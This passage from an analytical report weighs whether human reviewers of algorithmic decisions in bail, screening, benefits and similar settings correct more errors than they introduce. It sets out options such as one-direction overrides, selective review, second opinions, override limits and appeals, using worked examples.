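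Pooled averages are a poor guide to any one office. Reviewers in the same city, using the same algorithm on similar defendants, ranged from better than the algorithm to worse than chance. Results vary at least as much between settings, as the table shows.

| Setting | Net direction of review | What the researchers did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Net harm for 90% of judges, net gain for 10% | Behaviour of jailed defendants, which they estimated from a trend |
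| Bail, Dane County trial | Judge better than the algorithm at its own threshold | The algorithm at the judge's rate of cash bail; differences between judges |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Slightly less reoffending, more prison | Reoffending by people in prison, had judges released them |
| Federal probation, United States | Worse ranking of people by risk | The effect of closer supervision on rearrests |
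| Child welfare hotline, Allegheny County | Some correction of wrong scores; net effect unclear | Whether each decision to investigate was right |
| Breast screening, Germany, images marked normal | 20 cancers found, 1,885 needless recalls | Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed |
| Breast screening, Germany, rejected alerts | Unknown | Cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts |
| Heart sounds, failing AI | Physicians did worse as the AI did | Performance with real patients |
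| Heart valve scans, accurate AI | No gain in diagnosis | Performance on an ordinary mix of patients |
| Throat disease | Close to indiscriminate | The effect of a second look without AI |
| Primary care, Kenya | 48 of 115 harmful recommendations stopped | Good recommendations that clinicians rejected |
| Hiring | Worse hires where managers overrode more | How rejected applicants would have performed |

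## Using the result to keep, narrow or end review

The net result combines two kinds of override, many kinds of case and, in most offices, several reviewers, so some parts of review may help even when review as a whole introduces more errors than it corrects. Before ending review, an agency should find out whether it can keep the parts that help.

### Overrides in one direction only

The reviewer in the 10,000-case office is much better at clearing flags than at adding them. Suppose the office decides that a miss is four times as bad as a false flag. By clearing flags, she removes 280 false flags and adds 60 misses, which scores 280 − 4 × 60, or +40. By adding flags, she finds 20 misses but creates 130 false flags, which scores 4 × 20 − 130, or −50. Full review scores −10, a small net harm. If the office lets her clear flags but not add them, the score rises to +40, a gain equal to removing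 40 false flags.

The best rule depends on the harm weight.

| A miss is as bad as | Full review | Clearing flags only | Adding flags only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false flags | +70 | +160 | −90 | Clearing only |
| 4 false flags | −10 | +40 | −50 | Clearing only |
| 5 false flags | −50 | −20 | −30 | No review |
| 10 false flags | −250 | −320 | +70 | Adding only |

To decide whether the reviewer should be allowed to add flags or clear them, the office needs to count her corrections and introduced errors separately for each, with an interval for each. At a weight of four, the 95% interval is −92 to −8 for adding flags and −29 to 109 for clearing them. The office can therefore be fairly sure that it should stop her adding flags, but less sure that it gains anything by letting her clear them.

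The calculation also assumes that she would clear the same flags under the new rule. A reviewer who can only clear flags may clear them more readily, so the office should count the errors she corrects and introduces again after the change. DWP's arrangement is already close to a clearing-only rule, because its employees mostly see flagged requests.

Business forecasters show a similar split. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which staff could adjust a computer's sales forecast. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. A company with that record could let its planners lower forecasts freely but require strong evidence before they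 raise one. Alternatively, it could let them adjust in either direction and then correct for their usual bias, which also improved the forecasts.

Some records have too few overrides in one direction to test this option. About 99% of the federal probation officers' overrides raised a person's risk level, so there is almost no evidence of how well the officers would do if they could only lower it.

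### Review of certain cases only

An agency can also keep review where it helps and drop it elsewhere. The rule for checking form entries described earlier, from the November 2026 paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, can also be written as a cut-off on how likely the software is to be right. If q is that chance, r the chance that the entry is wrong after review, k the cost of a review and L the loss from an error, review is worthwhile when:

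q < 1 − r − k/L

Suppose that a review costs £2, an error costs £100 and the software is 95% likely to be right about an entry. The reviewer, as before, corrects 60% of wrong entries, so the errors she misses leave 2% of all entries wrong. If r counted only these errors, the cut-off would be 1 − 0.02 − 0.02, or 96%, and the office would send her the entry. But she also makes 2% of right entries wrong, which adds 1.9% to r and lowers the cut-off to 94.1%. The office should therefore accept the entry without review, which costs £5 on average, against £5.90 with review.

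If a reviewer's correction rate and false override rate are constant, r is (1 − q)(1 − c) + q × f, so it changes with q. Putting this into the rule gives a single cut-off of (c − k/L)/(c + f), about 93.5% here. An office that ignored the errors reviewers introduce would set the cut-off at 96.7% and lose money, on average, by reviewing entries between the two cut-offs.

The rule works only if q is accurate for the entry in question, and the paper doesn't test the rule on real reviewers. The rule also averages losses, which could hide a few disastrous entries among many harmless ones. The paper therefore adds fixed limits on the error rate for critical items such as account numbers and whether an amount is a debit or a credit. Showing that an error rate is below such a limit can take a large sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one entry in 1,000 is wrong, an office would have to check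 2,995 independent entries and find no errors.

Where software gives only a rough ranking, the agency can compare groups of similar cases instead. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) does this for hospital triage by dividing patients into seven groups within which the algorithm cannot distinguish between patients. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. Any skill the physician shows within a group must come from something the algorithm lacks.

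One policy left all but the highest-risk group to physicians. It admitted 99.7% of the patients who needed hospital admission and 77% of those who did not. Another left only one group to physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and 53.6% of those who did not. If the two kinds of patient were equally common, switching from the first policy to the second would avoid about ten needless admissions for each additional patient wrongly sent home. The paper cautions that the second policy may still be unsuitable, because clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who need it.

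The cases where human review helps are not always the obvious ones. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that managers at a car-parts retailer reduced profits overall when they overrode a data-driven tool. They did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining ones. One possible reason is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a product that is new to the market.

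Reviewers may prefer to concentrate on fewer cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or making sure borderline cases were marked fairly.

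But sending only uncertain cases to people can be unfair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that lenders often have less data on groups they have historically excluded, so predictions for applicants from those groups are more often uncertain. These applicants then wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, while others receive a quick and consistent answer. The article argues that withholding uncertain predictions from staff risks unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, and that showing the prediction with a warning is legally safer but may not lead to better decisions. An agency that selects cases this way should therefore report delays and errors for each group.

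### Review by certain reviewers only

If a minority of reviewers do much better than the rest, as among the bail judges, the agency could assign all reviews to them. It would risk overrating them, though, because the best results among many reviewers will be partly due to luck.

Suppose an office has 20 equally good reviewers, who each correct the usual 60% of the algorithm's errors and wrongly change the usual 2% of its correct decisions. Each reviews 500 cases, and the algorithm's error rate is 5%. On average, each reviewer corrects 15 errors and introduces 9.5, a net reduction of 5.5. Luck alone gives this net figure a standard deviation of about 5, so the best of the 20 will probably show a net reduction of about 15 errors and the worst a net increase of about four. If the office keeps the top five, who average a net reduction of about 11.5, their expected average in the next period is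 still 5.5, because they were never better than the others.

The office should therefore choose reviewers using one period's cases and judge them on the next period's. If true differences between reviewers are about as large as the differences due to luck, roughly half of a top reviewer's lead will carry over to the next period. The office should test categories of case the same way, since the best result among 20 categories will also be partly luck.

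At these rates, the office needs about 3,200 cases for a good chance of showing that a reviewer helps at all, and a person who reviews 500 cases a quarter would take more than a year and a half to finish them. Planted cases would be quicker. The office should also assign cases at random, so that no reviewer looks skilled only because her cases were easy.

Angelova and colleagues allowed for sampling error when they compared the judges, and concluded that no single oversight policy would suit all of them. They suggested training the less skilled judges to use the facts the skilled ones found useful, such as a defendant's financial resources, and constraining those who do not improve.

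### A second opinion, or a limit on overrides

An agency can require a second person to approve each override. In California, the SLO County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* requires an officer who wants to change a person's supervision level to email a justification to a supervisor, who records the reasons if she approves the change.

In the 10,000-case office, a second person would review 490 overrides. If she approved 80% of the corrections and 30% of the introduced errors, 240 corrections and 57 introduced errors would remain, and the net would rise from 110 to 183. If she approved everything, the net would stay at 110 and the office would still have to pay for her time. To raise the net, she has to block introduced errors at more than about 1.6 times the rate at which she blocks corrections. The account should therefore record the requests she refuses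 as well as those she approves. The federal probation officers also needed a superior's approval, and their overrides still made the ranking of people by risk worse.

The second opinion is probably worth more if the second person forms it before reading the first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments in which people who gave a verdict before seeing a wrong AI assessment were closer to what the testimony indicated than people who saw the assessment first. The experiments did not test whether reading a colleague's justification has the same effect, but it is reasonable to worry that it does.

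*Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes independence further by having a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, each person is wrong in 10%, and all their errors are independent. The arrangement then corrects 405 of the AI's errors and introduces 95 new ones, with 1,400 cases going to the second person. If each person is wrong in 20% of cases, it corrects 320 errors and introduces 380, so the office would do better with the AI alone. People and AI often get the same cases wrong, which would reduce the number of corrections. The first person also has to decide all 10,000 cases unaided, which takes more work than reviewing the AI's decisions.

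A cheaper option is to limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of them. Suppose she has one override for two days, and each day there is a 50% chance that an override would bring a gain, averaging 10 units, and otherwise it would do no good. Saving the override for the second day has an expected gain of 5 units, so she should use it on the first day only for a gain of at least 5. With more days and more overrides, the threshold depends on how many of each remain. If a few cases bring very large gains, she should wait for them.

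That model assumes that the caseworker knows the gain and that an override never does harm, so it doesn't establish whether a limit reduces errors. The example of the 10,000-case office suggests that a limit might. If its reviewer acted only on evidence of at least 19 to 1, she would make about 300 overrides instead of 490, and the net number of errors she corrected would rise from 110 to 154. A limit of 300 would have the same effect only if she gave up her weakest overrides, and the office would have to check that she did. A strict limit might also leave no overrides for families who ask for help late in the year. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the financial year, though Pokharel and colleagues note that staffing and intake schedules could explain this.

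### Moving effort to appeals

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that people should review an algorithm's decision only when someone affected by it appeals. One of their medical examples is a kidney allocation system, which might reasonably consider the distance between donor and recipient but overlook how long an organ takes to reach Hawaii. A patient there could point this out in an appeal.

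One proposal borrows several design choices from American courts. Where accuracy is the only question and the software is good at the task, the reviewer might change a decision only for "clear error". Where the complaint is that the model is unfair, the reviewer could consider the whole case afresh. A specialised team that hears many appeals might also notice patterns that no single case reveals.

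Appeals correct only wrong refusals. If, as assumed earlier, one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals and the panel is always right, appeals alone would correct 80 of the office's 400 false flags and introduce no errors. Staff would hear 170 appeals instead of reviewing 10,000 cases.

The comparison has to assume that appeals are available under every option. The scores below are measured in false flags avoided, and one miss counts as four false flags.

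| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | −10 | +40 |
| Clearing flags only | +40 | +64 |
| No review | 0 | +80 |

Appeals alone now do better, because they correct some of the errors a reviewer would have corrected, without adding the mistakes she would have made. If fewer than about one in seven wrongly refused claimants appealed, clearing flags would be better. Counting the harm of going without money during the wait would raise that threshold somewhat.

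Appeal rates can be low in practice. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people, people appealed 11.5% of refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals, according to Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems*, a second-hand source. This suggests that many wrong refusals go unchallenged, though the error rate among refusals nobody appealed may be lower than 80.7%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cohen, Babic and colleagues consider charging fees to discourage frivolous appeals, but also offering free assistance and paying people who win. An agency that relies on appeals should check a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed, to find out whom the process fails to reach.

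### When to count again

If none of these options produces a gain that persists in new cases, the error count supports ending review. An agency can do this gradually, starting with a few randomly chosen offices and checking whether the algorithm's own errors rise there once nobody expects review.

A decision to keep, narrow or end review applies only to the system that the agency measured. A new version of the algorithm requires a new count of errors, because a reviewer who prevented errors under the old version can add them when the algorithm improves. A new threshold also requires a new count, because it changes which errors the reviewer sees.

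A change in the mix of cases can do the same, even if the algorithm and the reviewers don't change. Suppose fraud becomes half as common in the office, so that 500 of 10,000 cases call for action instead of 1,000, and every rate stays the same. At a weight of four, full review goes from −10 to +78, because reviewers have fewer correct flags to clear by mistake. Review limited to clearing flags goes from +40 to +176.

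*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also recommends fresh evaluation after changes to the wider system, such as new form layouts, poorer scans or different processing before the software reads the form. Automatic monitoring can show that the incoming cases have changed, but only checking a sample against known answers can show whether accuracy has changed. The paper also suggests first running a new version in "shadow mode", where its outputs have no effect. An agency could use that period to estimate the new error rate before deciding who should review what. Errors also need to be recounted after a change in instructions or staff.

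### Reasons for review that are not about errors

Correcting mistakes is only one thing a person can add to an automated decision. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law article, distinguishes correcting errors from correcting bias and from adapting a decision to someone's situation, and groups all three under one of the roles a human might have. Agencies also keep reviewers because people have a claim to be heard, because somebody should answer for the decision, and because the public may not accept decisions that no human made.

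At a weight of four, full review harms the people affected by the equivalent of ten false flags in 10,000 cases, and it also takes staff time and causes delay. Someone could reasonably think a hearing for every claimant is worth that.

The agency should still check that review provides what it is supposed to. A caseworker who approves a refusal without contacting the claimant, for example, has not heard her side. Economy for Everyone gives the extreme example of Cigna, an American insurer whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in a system for refusing claims in batches. A doctor's name on such a refusal makes someone formally responsible but does little else for the patient. Green's warning about false security applies here, since the name may help the insurer avoid blame.

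An appeal may better meet the claim to be heard, because the person affected asks for it and can put her case. Cohen, Babic and colleagues report that offering an appeal tends to make people see a procedure as fairer, but they add that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving humans in AI decisions. An appeal could also make a procedure seem fairer without making it so, since even appeals that never succeed could reassure people.

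An agency may want a human to decide some matters whatever the error count. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies how to direct limited human effort to the parts of a case where it adds most. It suggests that the responsible body should decide in advance which parts a person always evaluates, such as ethics, safety and legal compliance. It also recommends telling the final decision-maker which parts no human has looked at.

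### Mistaken overrides as training data

In *Error in the Loop*, Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) argue for review even though they accept that most overrides are probably mistakes. They say some of these mistakes are useful because an algorithm can learn from them.

A parole algorithm needs new data to stay accurate, but if it decides alone, the only new outcomes come from prisoners it chose to release. This is called the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a model retrained only on accepted cases ends up as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. When a human reviewer overrides a refusal, the prisoner's outcome becomes visible. If he commits no crime, that is evidence that the algorithm was too strict about people like him, and if he does, that is evidence that it was right. Overriding an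 approval hides an outcome that the algorithm would have been able to learn from.

Copus and colleagues propose letting people override refusals but not approvals, partly because they think the demand for human oversight is strongest for refusals. They tested the idea on data about parole, credit and law school admissions, and in all three, simulated overrides of refusals significantly improved the predictive value of the new data. Because the overrides were simulated, the tests do not show how much an algorithm would learn from real officials, who may keep overriding refusals for the same narrow group of people.

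Wrong overrides can provide data for improving an algorithm, but they can also harm people who never agreed to help train it. A prisoner whom a parole board wrongly releases may rob someone, a borrower may end up in debt from a loan he can't repay, and a student may lose time and fees on a course she fails. Refusing to collect the data can also harm people. Laqueur and Copus (2024) found that many people stay in prison past their minimum sentence despite posing a low risk to public safety, and if an algorithm learned to be equally strict, prisoners would continue to be held unnecessarily.

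The argument is strongest where a wrong approval does modest harm and the agency actually retrains its software. It does not justify wrongly overriding approvals, as the office's reviewer does when she adds 130 false flags, because those mistakes hurt claimants and do not improve the algorithm.

Even when flags lead to refusals, an agency that wants data can pay a random sample of flagged claims instead of relying on the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer clears 340 flags, of which 60 were right. If a flag leads to refusal and each advance is worth about £570, those 60 payments to fraudsters cost about £34,000. The office could instead pay 50 flagged claimants chosen at random and track the outcomes. About 35 would be fraudsters, at a cost of roughly £20,000. The sample would be smaller but would represent all flagged claims, while the 340 include only people who looked honest to one reviewer.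 Sampling also lets the agency decide in advance how much harm it will accept, and exclude cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as those involving violent offenders.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that a clinician who rejects an AI's recommendation shows which action she prefers, and that developers can train on this preference, rather than on the outcome, as they train chatbots on human ratings. The software would learn good judgment if most overrides were correct. But in the 10,000-case office, 62% of overrides are mistakes after the algorithm improves, and software trained to copy them would make the same mistakes in cases that no reviewer sees.

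### Recording the other benefits

An agency that keeps review for these reasons should report each one separately, with its cost, and leave the error count alone.

| Benefit | What to count | Cost to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Claimants who put their case to a person with the power to change the decision | Staff time and delay |
| Accountability | Decisions for which a named official gave reasons and answered any challenge | Any net harm from that official's overrides |
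| Legitimacy | Survey answers from people on both the winning and losing side of decisions | Any net harm from review |
| Data for retraining | Overridden refusals whose outcome the agency later learned and used | Harm from the mistaken ones, and who bore it |

The office might write, "Reviewers cleared 340 flags. We learned the outcome in every case and used it to retrain the algorithm. Sixty of those decisions were mistakes, which cost about £34,000." The 60 still count as introduced errors. Any improvement from retraining will appear in the next account as a lower algorithm error rate, so the office would count it twice if it also recorded the 60 as errors caught.
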